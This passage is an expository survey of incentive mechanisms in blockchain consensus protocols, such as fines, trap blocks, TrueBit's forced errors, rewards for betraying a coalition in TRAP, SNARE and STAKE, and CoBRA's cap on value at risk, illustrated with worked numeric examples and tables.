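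The second adds deliberately invalid blocks as traps. A proposer finds out privately whether it may set one, for example by signing data in the previous block, since nobody else can compute its signature. It proposes an invalid block, waits to see who approves, and later reveals the signature to prove that it had permission. The protocol then pays it the usual reward for proposing a block and fines everyone who approved.

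The table applies their conditions to 100 participants with a quorum of 67, a fine of 100 and a loss L of 1,000. As before, t, k and h are the numbers of Byzantine, rational and altruistic participants.

| Design | Checking is an equilibrium if | Blind approval is an equilibrium if | Doing nothing is an equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard protocol** | Never | t = 0, or t + k is not exactly 67 | h ≤ 65 and t ≤ 66 |
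| **Fines** | 1 ≤ t ≤ 33 | t = 0 | h ≤ 65 |
| **Fines and traps** | t ≤ 33 | Never | h ≤ 65 |

In the standard protocol, rational participants check blocks only if each of their votes could determine whether an invalid block is approved. That requires t to be exactly q − 1, so that one careless vote completes the quorum. The other participants must also be numerous enough to approve valid blocks alone. With 100 participants and a quorum of 67, both conditions cannot hold together, because 66 Byzantine participants would leave only 34 others.

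Checking blocks can be an equilibrium when the quorum is a bare majority. If 101 participants need 51 votes, this happens when exactly 50 of them are Byzantine. But if one more turns Byzantine, the Byzantine participants can approve invalid blocks without anyone's help. A safer design would not depend on a single vote, but then nobody would have a reason to check blocks, just as nobody has a reason to forward messages in the Dolev-Strong protocol.

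Blind approval does not damage the ledger as long as at least 34 of the 100 participants are altruistic, because the other 66 cannot form a quorum. But if 10 participants are Byzantine, 60 are rational and 30 are altruistic, an invalid block gets 70 votes and enters the ledger.

The upper limit of 33 Byzantine participants in the other two designs is the usual liveness limit, n − q. Above it, nobody earns rewards and checking wastes money, regardless of the fines.

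### Why fines alone are not enough

A fine deters blind approval only if there are invalid blocks to approve. If every participant is altruistic or rational, proposers have no reason to produce an invalid block, so a participant who approves every block without checking it never pays a fine.

When altruists and checking participants reject all invalid blocks, blind approval saves c per block and brings an expected fine of F × t/n. Checking is therefore worthwhile if

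t/n ≥ c/F

If c is 0.1 and F is 100, at least 0.1% of participants have to be Byzantine. One is enough in a group of 100, but a network of 10,000 needs ten. Rational participants in the larger network would therefore have less reason to check blocks if it had nine Byzantine participants than if it had ten.

This calculation also assumes that Byzantine participants propose an invalid block at every opportunity, as rational participants who prepare for the worst expect. But an attacker with 20 validators could behave well for a year, and participants who judge by experience would conclude that checking is pointless. With traps, participants regularly encounter invalid blocks even when no attacker is active.

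### How often to set a trap

Let p be the fraction of blocks that are invalid. A participant who approves blindly pays an expected fine of pF per block. In return, it saves the cost of checking, and it may also collect rewards for invalid blocks that the ledger accepts. Its advantage over a participant who checks is therefore at most R + c. Blind approval is always worse if the expected fine exceeds this:

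p > (R + c)/F

With a reward of 1, a checking cost of 0.1 and a fine of 100, p must exceed 1.1/100, or 1.1%, which is about one block in 91. The next table shows the average payoff per block for a rational participant when everyone else is altruistic and traps make up 1.2% of blocks.

| | Standard protocol | Fines | Fines and traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| **Approve blindly** | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.21 |
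| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is stricter than necessary because it counts the extra reward on every block, although the participant can earn it only on invalid ones. Counting the reward only on invalid blocks changes the condition to pF > pR + c, or p > c/(F − R), which is about 0.1% in the example. The extra margin is useful because Byzantine proposers may refuse to set traps when their turn comes. If a third of proposers refused, a planned rate of 1.2% would fall to 0.8%, still well above the 0.1% that the incentive requires.

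A larger fine lets the protocol use fewer traps. Raising the fine to 1,000 lowers the bound to 0.11%, so the protocol wastes fewer rounds on blocks it will reject. But each participant then has to lock up a deposit at least ten times as large. A bug in popular checking software would also cost participants more, since everyone who relied on it might approve the same invalid block.

Traps also have to resemble real attacks. If they always contained the same kind of error, such as a payment from an empty account, participants would soon learn to check only for that error.

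### Forced errors in TrueBit

Reynouard and colleagues took the idea of deliberate errors from TrueBit, which Teutsch and Reitwießner introduced in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017). TrueBit lets Ethereum users pay a stranger, called the solver, to run a calculation that is too long for every miner to repeat. Anyone who puts down a deposit can act as a verifier and challenge the answer.

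If there is a challenge, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation, and Ethereum's miners run only that step. Reynouard and colleagues suggest that a similar procedure could settle disputes over whether a fined participant approved an invalid block.

The harder problem was to give someone a reason to look for errors. Teutsch and Reitwießner considered paying verifiers to check, but verifiers could take the money without checking. They also considered a reward for finding errors, but verifiers would not bother to look unless they expected to find some. So they kept the reward and guaranteed that there would be errors to find. TrueBit forces the solver to submit a wrong answer to one task in a thousand on average, and verifiers who report it win a jackpot.

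Participants must not know in advance which tasks contain a forced error. The solver first commits to both a right and a wrong answer. A random draw, based on a secret number from the solver and a value from Ethereum's next block, then decides which answer the solver must submit. Verifiers learn the result of the draw only after the challenge period ends. The user still gets the right answer, because the solver has to reveal it if someone reports the forced error.

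TrueBit mainly pays people for finding errors, whereas the protocol of Reynouard and colleagues fines people for missing them. If a check costs 0.1 and one task in a thousand contains a forced error, a lone verifier needs a jackpot of at least 100 to break even. TrueBit's users fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the calculation. A voting protocol can avoid most of this expense because every voter, unlike a TrueBit verifier who skips a task, signs a statement about the block and can lose a deposit if the statement is wrong.

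A verifier could also try to take money from the others by claiming the same jackpot under several names. TrueBit therefore pays each of m challengers J/2ᵐ⁻¹, where J is the jackpot for a single challenger. Two challengers get J in total and three get three quarters of J, so a verifier gains nothing by using extra names.

But an attacker can use this rule to drive honest verifiers away. It finds a forced error and challenges it under a hundred names, which destroys the jackpot for everyone. If verifiers give up as a result, the attacker can submit a false answer that nobody checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner respond that verifiers should choose tasks at random, so that the attacker cannot predict which ones they will skip. With an average of five honest verifiers per task, the chance that at least one checks the false answer is over 99%.

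In *SEDULity* (2025), a newer design for a blockchain based on machine-learning tasks, the participant who does a task can hide a small number, called a flag, in the calculation. A verifier who repeats the work can find the flag and collect an extra reward, which a verifier who reports "pass" without checking misses. The result is valid whatever the flag is, so the test does not waste a block.

### Telling some participants not to check

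*Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) presents a solution without fines or traps. Its game resembles the endorsement game, except that voting also has a cost, there are no altruists, and each participant has a publicly known number.

Approving blindly can be an equilibrium here too, but there is another in which valid blocks succeed and invalid blocks fail. In the second, the q − t − 1 participants with the highest numbers vote without checking, and the other rational participants check.

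Suppose 20 of 100 participants are Byzantine and the quorum is 67 votes. The last 46 participants vote blindly, while the rational ones among the first 54 check. An invalid block can then get at most 20 + 46 = 66 votes, one short of a quorum. Each participant who is supposed to check knows that skipping the check could let an invalid block into the ledger, so it checks if the resulting loss would be large enough.

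The protocol also saves work when proposals fail. Participants propose blocks in the order of their numbers, and rational ones propose only valid blocks. If the first 20 blocks are all invalid, everyone concludes that the Byzantine participants have used up their turns and approves the twenty-first block without checking it.

Reynouard and colleagues object that this equilibrium requires knowing the exact number of Byzantine participants. It is efficient because it leaves no safety margin, so a small error in that number makes it fail. If there are 21 instead of 20, an invalid block can get 67 votes and enter the ledger. If there are only 15, it can get at most 61, so one more blind vote would not get it accepted and the remaining participants have no reason to check. The designer would have to assign new roles whenever the number changed, but nobody can observe it on an open blockchain.

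Fines and traps use more resources, since they require everyone to check blocks and they waste some blocks. But the designer only needs to know that t is no greater than n − q. If checking takes few resources, fines and traps are probably the better choice.

### Sharing the work of checking

Even with fines and traps, participants can save money by forming a group in which one member checks each block and tells the others whether to approve it. In a group of ten whose members take turns, each pays an average of 0.01 per block instead of 0.1. Larger groups save each member more, so others will want to join. A member who sets a trap can also warn the rest.

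The blocks still get checked, but the ledger now depends on fewer independent checks. If the member whose turn it is to check is Byzantine, it can get the whole group to approve an invalid block. BARNE does not rule out such groups because it covers only deviations by a single participant.

Reynouard and colleagues suggest paying part of the fine to whoever reports the offence. Suppose the reporter gets half. A member of the group of ten who finds an invalid block can tell the other nine that the block is valid, wait for them to sign, and report them all. The member earns 9 × 50 = 450, far more than the 0.09 per block saved by belonging to the group. Members who foresee this will not trust what the others tell them about a block. Following the protocol is then an equilibrium in a single round, and it also resists coalitions.

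In repeated play, the group can punish a traitor by permanently excluding it. In the example, the traitor then loses 0.09 per block, which cancels its gain of 450 after 5,000 blocks, or about 14 hours if the blockchain adds a block every ten seconds. A validator who expects to stay for years may therefore prefer to remain loyal. Reynouard and colleagues acknowledge that the result for a single round may not carry over to repeated play and leave the conditions for repeated play to future work.

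Paying reporters also weakens the fine, because a participant can report itself from a second account. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) describes this loophole in systems like TrueBit, where a dishonest proposer can challenge its own claim and avoid any loss. If a blind approver gets half its fine back by reporting itself, a fine of 100 deters it no more than a fine of 50, and the bound on the frequency of traps doubles to 2.2%. If the reporter received the whole fine, the fine might not deter blind approval at all. TrueBit gives challengers at most half of a cheating solver's deposit, so solvers cannot profit by exposing themselves.

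A protocol can also make participants prove that they did the work themselves. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces forced errors and jackpots with such a proof. Everyone who runs a calculation submits a digital fingerprint of the intermediate results combined with a secret, then reveals one randomly chosen part. Somebody who only copied the final answer cannot produce this proof. A voting protocol could require the same from every voter, though votes would be longer and take more effort to verify.

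### Punishing free-riders without fines

Participants who meet in every round might try to discipline one another without changing the protocol. For example, they could stop approving blocks for a while whenever someone approves an invalid one, so that the free-rider loses rewards. Reynouard and colleagues reject this approach because Byzantine participants could repeatedly approve invalid blocks on purpose, stalling the ledger while the rational participants punished each other. A fine avoids this because it affects only the participant who signed the invalid block.

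### When nobody votes

*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2025, claims that blind approval is a globally stable BARNE in the standard protocol, while honest checking is not even locally stable. With fines and deliberate errors, honest checking becomes the only globally stable BARNE, and blind approval is never a BARNE.

Honesty is not the only equilibrium. Suppose 10 participants are Byzantine, 60 are rational and 30 are altruistic, with a quorum of 67. If the rational participants all do nothing, a valid block gets 30 votes. One more vote would still leave it short of the quorum, so no rational participant has a reason to check or approve blocks. The 2020 committee game has the same kind of equilibrium, which resembles the gridlock that Halaburda and colleagues found.

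Doing nothing, which Reynouard and colleagues call the cold start equilibrium, is not globally stable. It stops being an equilibrium when at least 66 participants are altruistic, because a single rational vote can then complete the quorum and earn the reward. But in the mix above, both checking and doing nothing are equilibria, and both remain so after small changes in the numbers. The theorem does not determine which of them a new blockchain will reach.

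Fining inactive participants would be risky, because they look the same as obedient ones whose connections have failed. Reynouard and colleagues suggest that proposers switch to empty blocks when the ledger stops growing. An empty block takes no work to check, so a participant loses nothing by approving it and earns a reward if enough others do the same. Their model does not cover this remedy, so they have not proved that participants would return to checking full blocks once the ledger was growing again.

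## Rewarding participants who betray a coalition

A BARNE only ensures that no participant gains by deviating alone, but forking a ledger usually takes a group. In the four-validator example, D could not fork the ledger until it had bribed C. One defence is to pay any member of such a group who exposes the fork before it becomes final, so that each has a reason to betray the others.

### What a bribed participant compares

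Suppose t Byzantine and k rational participants form a coalition to spend the same coins twice. Let G be the loot and L each participant's deposit. The Byzantine members only want the fork to succeed, so they leave the loot to the rational ones, who get G/k each. If slashing is certain, a rational participant joins a fork that it expects to succeed when

G/k > L

If the loot is $10 million and the coalition has 25 rational members, a deposit of $400,000 is enough to deter them, but if only one member is rational, the deposit has to be as large as the whole loot.

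A briber may also pay with its own money. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes guided bribes, which reward anyone who misbehaves as instructed, from effective bribes, which pay only if the attack succeeds. With effective bribes, everyone following the protocol is an equilibrium, and so is everyone taking the bribe. With guided bribes, following the protocol is not an equilibrium unless there are penalties, because a participant who takes the bribe is paid even if the attack fails.

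Slashing can make following the protocol an equilibrium again, but there may still be another equilibrium in which everyone takes the bribe. Karakostas and colleagues find that an attacker can sustain this bad equilibrium more cheaply if the attack lowers the coin's price further. Suppose a participant has a deposit of 100 coins worth $10 each. If it expects the attack to succeed anyway and the price to fall to $2, refusing the bribe saves a deposit worth only $200. A bribe slightly above $200 is then enough, whereas it would have to exceed $1,000 if the price stayed at $10.

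### How TRAP works

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Trap*, add a reward for betrayal. Their protocol, TRAP, works under partial synchrony, with f as the largest whole number below n/3. It has five steps:

1. **Provisional decision.** Participants lock up deposits and vote on a block. Any fork at this stage leaves signatures from at least f + 1 participants on conflicting messages. The coalition can give block X to some altruistic participants and block Y to others, but neither block is final yet.
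2. **Encrypted commitments.** Every participant broadcasts an encrypted message. It normally contains a fingerprint of the provisional block, but a betrayer encrypts the conflicting signatures, which are proof of fraud. Nobody can tell the two kinds of message apart.
3. **Lists.** Every participant broadcasts a list of the first n − f commitments it received.
4. **Reveal.** Participants publish their decryption keys. If n − f fingerprints match, the block becomes final.
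5. **Slashing and reward.** If proof of fraud appears, participants exclude the people it incriminates and hold another vote to pick one betrayer at random. The winner gets a reward R, and the protocol slashes all the other proven cheats, including the betrayers who did not win. It then keeps one of the two blocks or merges them.

A betrayer qualifies for the reward only if their commitment appears on at least f + 1 lists. Without this rule, Byzantine members could threaten to claim the reward themselves as soon as somebody else revealed a betrayal, which would discourage rational members from going first.

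Suppose 20 of 100 participants are Byzantine, 25 are rational and 55 are altruistic, so f is 33 and a quorum is 67. If five rational members betray, 40 colluders remain. They need 27 altruistic participants on each side of the fork, or 54 in total, so the fork can still succeed. If six betray, the remaining 39 need 28 on each side, or 56, which is one more than there are. In general, the number of betrayers m has to satisfy

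m > (k + t − n)/2 + f

A member who expects m − 1 others to betray will do so too if

R/m − (m − 1) × L/m > G/k

The left side is its average payoff from a 1/m chance of the reward and an (m − 1)/m chance of losing its deposit. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli set R = f × L, so the cheats' deposits always cover the reward. A group of rational participants therefore cannot profit by staging a fraud and betraying itself, because it would be paying the reward out of its own deposits. The condition becomes

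L > G × m / (k × (f − m + 1))

In the example, the deposit must exceed about $86,000. With a deposit of $90,000, the reward is $2.97 million and betrayal pays $420,000 on average, compared with $400,000 for joining the fork. This deposit is less than a quarter of what slashing alone would require, because 33 deposits fund one reward. A deposit slightly above G/f, or about $303,000 here, is enough for every mix of participants that TRAP permits.

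TRAP requires n to be greater than both 3k/2 + 3t and 2(k + t), so a coalition must include fewer than half of the participants. The paper illustrates the idea with seven generals, two of them Byzantine and one bribed, but this example narrowly fails the first condition because 3k/2 + 3t is 7.5. In their later work on SNARE, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh find that neither condition is necessary. With their correction, TRAP tolerates coalitions of up to about 56% of participants, as long as fewer than a third of participants are Byzantine.

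### When a reward is necessary

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also prove that a protocol needs such a reward to tolerate both f Byzantine participants and larger coalitions that include rational ones. Since a quorum can be no larger than n − f, a coalition of more than f members can fork the ledger under partial synchrony unless at least m of them refuse to help. The protocol therefore has to make betraying the coalition more profitable for rational members than helping it fork the ledger.

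The problem also arises without Byzantine participants. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) shows that a protocol designed to survive as many crashes as possible cannot tolerate even one rational participant unless it rewards betrayal. For example, a protocol that must survive two crashes among five participants needs a quorum of three. A single rational participant can then sign block X with two of the others and block Y with the remaining two.

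These results assume that the loot may be larger than any punishment. In SNARE's version of the proof, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh state explicitly that if a participant can lose at most P, some loot is large enough to outweigh that loss. A protocol that limits the loot and can slash deposits before their owners withdraw them may not need a reward. CoBRA takes this approach, using a synchronous network.

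### SNARE: using a larger quorum

A protocol can also avoid paying betrayers by making the final vote harder to fork. SNARE, which Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh published in March 2026 as work in progress, adapts TRAP to n = 5f + 1 participants and a quorum of 4f + 1.

Suppose a coalition of C participants wants to create b conflicting ledgers, or branches. Its members can vote on every branch, but each altruistic participant votes on only one. Each branch therefore needs q − C altruistic participants of its own, where q is the quorum. Since there are n − C of them,

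b × (q − C) ≤ n − C

which gives

C ≥ (b × q − n) / (b − 1)

With f = 20, there are 101 participants and the quorum is 81. Two branches require (2 × 81 − 101)/1 = 61 colluders. The other 40 participants can split into two groups of 20, and each group completes a quorum with the coalition. With 60 colluders, the two branches would need 21 altruistic participants each, or 42 in total, but only 41 remain. Three branches require 71 colluders, four require 75 and five require 76.

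Up to 60 colluders, SNARE needs no deposits, because no payoff can tempt participants into a fork that they cannot create. It does need one extra round of messages after the provisional decision. Without that round, 21 colluders can cause a conflict:

1. Everyone votes for block X, but the network delays messages so that only one altruistic participant sees a full quorum and accepts X.
2. The protocol tries again. The 21 colluders vote for block Y together with 60 altruistic participants who never saw the quorum for X, which makes 81 votes.

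In the extra round, all participants broadcast their provisional decisions, and a block becomes final only if 81 of them match. The 21 colluders cannot create two such quorums. The round delays finality by one message, but participants can start on the next block in the meantime.

*Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* proposes a protocol that also does not rely on paying participants to betray a coalition. It works with fewer than n/4 Byzantine participants and coalitions of less than half of all participants. Participants exchange the signatures they have collected, so altruistic ones find the double signatures themselves. A larger quorum also helps. With 101 participants and f = 25, two quorums of 76 have at least 51 members in common, so 50 colluders cannot complete both.

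Larger quorums make it easier to halt the ledger. With 60 colluders, SNARE has 41 altruistic participants, so the ledger stops growing unless at least 40 colluders vote for each block. SNARE also tolerates only 20% Byzantine participants, compared with almost a third in TRAP.

### Extending SNARE with deposits

With more than 60 colluders, SNARE uses TRAP's encrypted commitments and reward. Any two quorums share at least 61 members, so a fork exposes at least 61 cheats. The deposits of 60 of them fund the reward, so each deposit can be smaller than in TRAP. The table shows the minimum deposit for loot of $10 million per extra branch, with 20 Byzantine participants.

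| Colluders out of 101 | Betrayers needed | Most branches possible | Minimum deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **61** | 1 | 2 | $4,100 |
| **65** | 3 | 2 | $11,500 |
| **70** | 5 | 2 | $17,900 |
| **71** | 6 | 3 | $42,800 |
| **74** | 7 | 3 | $48,000 |

The deposit more than doubles between 70 and 71 colluders, mainly because a third branch doubles the loot.

The limit is 74 colluders, or about 73%. After participants exclude the 61 proven cheats, the remaining 40 vote to choose the winner, and this vote works only if fewer than a third of them are colluders. At most 13 of the 40 can therefore be colluders, which gives 61 + 13 = 74. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh suggest avoiding the vote by paying every betrayer a fixed reward. This would raise the limit to 80 colluders, but the deposit would have to be about 1.6% of the loot even for a double spend, compared with less than 0.2% in the table. They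 leave a full analysis for future work.

### Why a result for one round may fail in many

TRAP's analysis covers a single decision, but participants in a blockchain reach decisions continually and can respond to what others did earlier. As in the forwarding game, repetition can sustain behaviour that would not be an equilibrium in a single round. Results of this kind are called folk theorems.

*Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* applies this idea to TRAP. Coalition members agree to fork the ledger in every round and to stop cooperating permanently if any member betrays the others. In the example with a $90,000 deposit, betrayal pays $420,000 once, while two successful forks pay a loyal member $800,000. Loyalty can therefore be an equilibrium, and the members prefer it to the equilibrium in which they betray each other.

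The theorem applies when the coalition has more than f + 2 members. With n = 3f + 1, a single betrayer can stop a fork only if the coalition is no larger than f + 2. In a larger coalition, a member who expects the others to stay loyal has little reason to betray them, even in a single round.

However, the theorem assumes that every fork pays the same. After the first theft, users may leave, the coin's price may collapse, and the protocol may use the conflicting signatures to expel the thieves. The threat to end the coalition is weaker if there is little left to steal.

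### STAKE: betting that forks usually fail

In *STAKE*, Naderi and Gramoli (2026) try to solve the problem of repeated play. Their protocol, published in October, is supposed to work when just over a third of participants are altruistic, fewer than a third are Byzantine and the rest are rational. It keeps TRAP's encrypted commitments but divides the slashed deposits equally among all valid betrayers. Betrayers get their own deposits back as spendable money and temporarily leave the voting committee, so they cannot immediately join another attack.

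STAKE requires only small deposits because it assumes that a fork usually fails. To create several branches, an attacker must prevent groups of altruistic participants from receiving one another's messages. Naderi and Gramoli model the network as a disk and assume that each branch requires a separate attempt to delay all messages across one radius. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 10%, the probability that all attempts succeed is 1% for two attempts, 0.1% for three and 0.01% for four.

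Let W be a participant's liquid funds, which it can try to spend more than once. Suppose the protocol catches all t Byzantine attackers. A betrayer's share of their deposits is t × L/k. A rational participant who stays loyal gains W with probability of about p² and loses its deposit, so it expects p² × W − L. Betrayal is better if

L/W > k × p² / (t + k)

If the Byzantine participants also hand over their own loot as bribes, the condition becomes

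L/W > p²

The table shows the deposit needed for every $1 million of liquid funds when a third of participants are of each type.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Without bribes | With bribes |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | $0.50 | $1 |
| **1%** | $50 | $100 |
| **10%** | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Naderi and Gramoli conclude that a deposit of $500 can be enough for someone who transfers $1 billion. This figure comes from the top row, where p is 0.1% and a double spend succeeds once in a million attacks. If p were 1%, the deposit would have to be 100 times larger. As evidence that p is low, they note that they know of no successful double spend on Bitcoin since 2013, but this may also mean that few people have tried. TRAP and SNARE do not assume a low p, because they let the attacker control the delays.

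The formula also underestimates the danger of repeated attempts. It uses p² for the chance of a double spend, although the model lets the attacker make more than two attempts per block. With three attempts at p = 10%, the expected loot is 2.9% of W instead of 1%, and with ten it is about 35%. Ten attempts are within the paper's limit, which requires the number of attempts times p to be below about 1.1. With ten attempts, the deposit with bribes would have to be about $350,000 per $1 million instead of $10,000. Naderi and Gramoli argue that each attempt exposes the attacker to slashing. But delaying messages leaves no signature, so an attacker might wait until it has split the network before signing conflicting blocks.

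The proof also does not settle whether betrayal remains the better choice when the game repeats. Naderi and Gramoli argue that it does, because betrayal is better in each round. But shirking is also better in each round of the forwarding game, and repetition can still sustain forwarding.

Suppose p is 10%, there are equal numbers of Byzantine and rational participants, and each has $1 million in liquid funds and a deposit of $11,000. With bribes, each rational member receives $20,000 on average from an attack and loses its deposit, for a net gain of $9,000, whereas betrayal pays $11,000. But if the Byzantine participants invite only loyal members to the next attack, a loyal member nets $18,000 on average from the two attacks, so loyalty may be more profitable than betrayal. A deposit above $20,000 would prevent this by making every attack unprofitable on average, provided that p² is the right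 probability.

### What the rewards depend on

All three protocols assume that messages and computation cost almost nothing. The theorem by Wong and colleagues rules out exact (k,t)-robustness when messages are costly. TRAP and STAKE add several rounds of messages to every block, even though fraud should be rare. The reward for betrayal gives participants no reason to send these messages in the absence of fraud, because it is paid only when there is fraud to expose. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli leave these costs for future work. SNARE without deposits is less affected because it adds only one round.

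The designer must also know how much a fork could earn. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli suggest that in a payment system, the loot is the total of all payments in the decision, but that total leaves out profits from betting against the coin. In the TRAP example with a $90,000 deposit, an outside profit of just over $500,000, shared among the 25 rational members, would make the fork more attractive than betrayal. With the recommended deposit of $303,000, betrayal pays about $1.4 million on average, so the loot would have to be about 3.5 times as large as expected for the fork to be more attractive.

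Finally, a betrayer has to believe the reward is worth having. TRAP's reward is a lottery. With six betrayers, one wins the reward and the other five lose their deposits. Suppose a participant owns $1 million and its utility is the square root of its wealth. With the $90,000 deposit, it prefers a certain $400,000 from the fork to a one-in-six chance of $2.97 million. It would betray the coalition with the $303,000 deposit, or for a large enough fixed reward, which SNARE proposes. The protocol also pays the reward in coins, which may lose value when the public learns that nearly half of the participants tried to steal from it.

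Even the larger deposit may fail to prevent a fork if one person runs many validators. An owner of 15 of the 25 rational validators would get $6 million from the fork. By betraying the coalition, the owner could win about $10 million but would lose 14 deposits worth $4.2 million, for a net gain of less than $6 million. A coalition of separate owners could also make betrayal unprofitable by requiring each member to lock money in a smart contract and forfeit it for betraying the others.

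## How many altruistic participants a protocol still needs

Rewards for betrayal let a protocol work with fewer altruistic participants, but TRAP, SNARE and STAKE all still need some. *CoBRA*, by Avarikioti and colleagues, studies how few are enough in a proof-of-stake payment system. It proves limits for quorum protocols in general and presents a protocol for synchronous networks that needs only 34 altruists among 100 validators, instead of the usual 67.

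The proofs assume that the set of validators is fixed and that users don't follow the voting, but accept a payment once they see a valid certificate for it. As before, rational validators may collude, and they count only profits that the ledger guarantees.

### How one rational validator can break a protocol

Suppose there are 100 validators and the quorum is 67, so f = 33. With 33 Byzantine and 67 altruistic validators, the ledger cannot fork, because two conflicting blocks would each need 34 altruistic votes, or 68 in total, and there are only 67 altruistic validators.

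If one of the altruists is instead rational and joins the Byzantine validators, the coalition has 34 votes. Each block then needs only 33 more, which the 66 remaining altruists can supply in two groups of 33. As in the four-validator example, the coalition votes for block X with one group and block Y with the other, while the network delays messages between the groups.

Under partial synchrony, no deposit is large enough to deter the rational validator, because the message delay can outlast any withdrawal period the designer chooses. The validator spends its coins on both branches and withdraws its deposit before the two groups can compare votes. Since it loses nothing, any gain makes the attack worthwhile.

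The general theorem is that no quorum protocol is secure under partial synchrony, whatever the size of its quorum, if

t ≥ ⌈h/2⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The condition comes from counting votes. As before, liveness limits the quorum to n − t, which equals h + k. The coalition and the smaller half of the altruists have t + k + ⌊h/2⌋ votes between them. That is enough for the largest permitted quorum when t is at least half of h. In the example, h is 66 and t is 33, so the condition just holds.

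### When fewer validators are Byzantine

The abstract of *CoBRA* states this limit more loosely, ruling out security whenever Byzantine and rational validators together exceed a third of the total. The paper's theorems leave some of those cases open.

Suppose 20 validators are Byzantine, 14 are rational and 66 are altruistic. The coalition of 34 exceeds a third, but 20 is less than half of 66, so the first theorem does not apply. A second theorem rules out a quorum of size q if

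q ≤ t + k + ⌊h/2⌋

and if there is no limit on at least one of three things: the liquid funds of rational validators, the bribes that dishonest users can pay, or the rewards for taking part. In the example, the right side is 20 + 14 + 33 = 67, so a quorum of 67 is too small.

In this case the rational validators need one another's votes, so a designer could try paying them to betray the coalition. This fails in the proof because the coalition steals more than all the deposits in a quorum, and therefore more than any reward those deposits could fund. Validators who start with little money can still reach that amount if rewards are unlimited, because while the network is split they can spend their coins on both branches, earn more by taking part, and spend the new coins too.

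This is why Avarikioti and colleagues think TRAP does not extend from a single decision to a blockchain. A designer may be able to limit how much can be stolen in one block, but not across an unlimited series of blocks.

The second theorem does not apply with a larger quorum. If the designer knows that at most 20 validators are Byzantine, they can raise the quorum to 80. The ledger is then safe with up to 39 rational validators, which leaves 41 altruists. With 40 rational validators, t is half of h and the first theorem applies. In general, this approach requires h > 2t. SNARE's quorum of 81 out of 101 is calculated the same way.

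The drawback is that if the 20 Byzantine validators stay silent, the ledger halts unless all 80 others vote, so the rewards must attract every rational validator.

### What a known limit on delays changes

In a synchronous network, altruists can compare their votes within a known time Δ*, and the protocol can hold deposits for longer than that. Fewer altruists are then enough, as long as the coalition cannot form a quorum by itself.

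A coalition of 33 Byzantine and 34 rational validators has all 67 votes needed for a certificate. It can produce a different certified block for every user and spend the same coins with each. No altruist sees these blocks before the users accept them, and with enough users the stolen amount exceeds any deposit.

Because the quorum can be at most h + k, no choice of quorum prevents this when t ≥ h. Avarikioti and colleagues gave that condition in the June 2025 version of their paper. The 2026 version has t + k ≥ h instead, which looks like a mistake because it would rule out their own protocol. With a quorum of 67, the coalition can have at most 66 members, so at least 34 of the 100 validators must be altruistic.

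Fast payments can still be unsafe under synchrony, because a coalition can split the altruists for less than Δ* and carry out the earlier attacks in that time. A third theorem shows that, under the same conditions on t, h and q, a protocol cannot finalise every payment before Δ* has passed unless something limits how much the coalition can steal.

### Capping the value at risk

CoBRA adds rules to an existing quorum protocol with n = 3f + 1 and a quorum of 2f + 1. It works with up to f Byzantine validators and a coalition of up to 2f:

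1. A validator that sees a certificate for a block passes it on to everyone. If no conflicting certificate arrives within Δ*, the validator treats the block as final and signs a finality vote.
2. The validator can also finalise newer blocks without waiting, as long as the payments in them add up to no more than D, the deposit of a single validator.
3. Later blocks record the finality votes. Users accept a payment only when 2f + 1 validators have cast finality votes for its block, so at least one altruist must have finalised it.
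4. Validators who see a conflict stop finalising blocks and permanently bar the double voters from withdrawing their deposits.

Withdrawals take longer than 2Δ*, because participants can take that long to detect a conflict. The coalition can create a second block just before news of the first reaches everyone, and news of the second may take another Δ* to spread.

The table shows the effect of the cap when each deposit is $1 million and 33 of 100 validators are Byzantine. All the rational validators join the attack, and the Byzantine validators let them keep all the proceeds. One branch would have existed without the attack, so the proceeds are what the coalition spends on the other branches.

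| Rational validators | Altruists | Altruists needed per branch | Branches | Loot | Gain per rational validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 66 | 33 | 2 | $1 million | $1 million |
| **17** | 50 | 17 | 2 | $1 million | $59,000 |
| **32** | 35 | 2 | 17 | $16 million | $500,000 |
| **33** | 34 | 1 | 34 | $33 million | $1 million |

No validator gains more than the $1 million deposit it loses. If validators could finalise $10 million per branch without waiting, each rational validator in the last row would gain $10 million.

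In the first and last rows, the rational validators break even and follow the protocol only because of the convention about ties. Avarikioti and colleagues assume that Byzantine validators have no money apart from their deposits, but a briber who could add even $1,000 per rational validator would make the attack profitable. In their model, validators who respond to outside incentives count as Byzantine, but then a bribe to one more validator could push t above f. A designer could lower the cap to leave some margin. With a cap of $500,000, bribing all 33 rational validators in the last row would cost more than $16.5 million.

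The same assumption protects users against censorship. CoBRA pays rewards only for periods in which at least 67 different validators have had blocks accepted. Since the coalition has at most 66 members, at least one of those 67 is altruistic and will include any valid transaction. Byzantine validators can bribe others to reject the altruists' blocks, but then nobody earns rewards and the money for bribes runs out. Rational validators may take the bribes until then, so CoBRA guarantees only that a transaction will be included eventually. An attacker with outside funds could delay it for longer.

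If more than a third of validators are Byzantine, they can fork the ledger regardless of incentives. CoBRA then uses the cap to compensate users. With 100 validators, the coalition can double-spend coins worth at most 33 deposits, and its conflicting votes expose at least 34 validators, whose deposits cover the losses. This requires at least 34 of the other validators to be altruistic and able to agree on which payments to honour.

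### Lifting the cap

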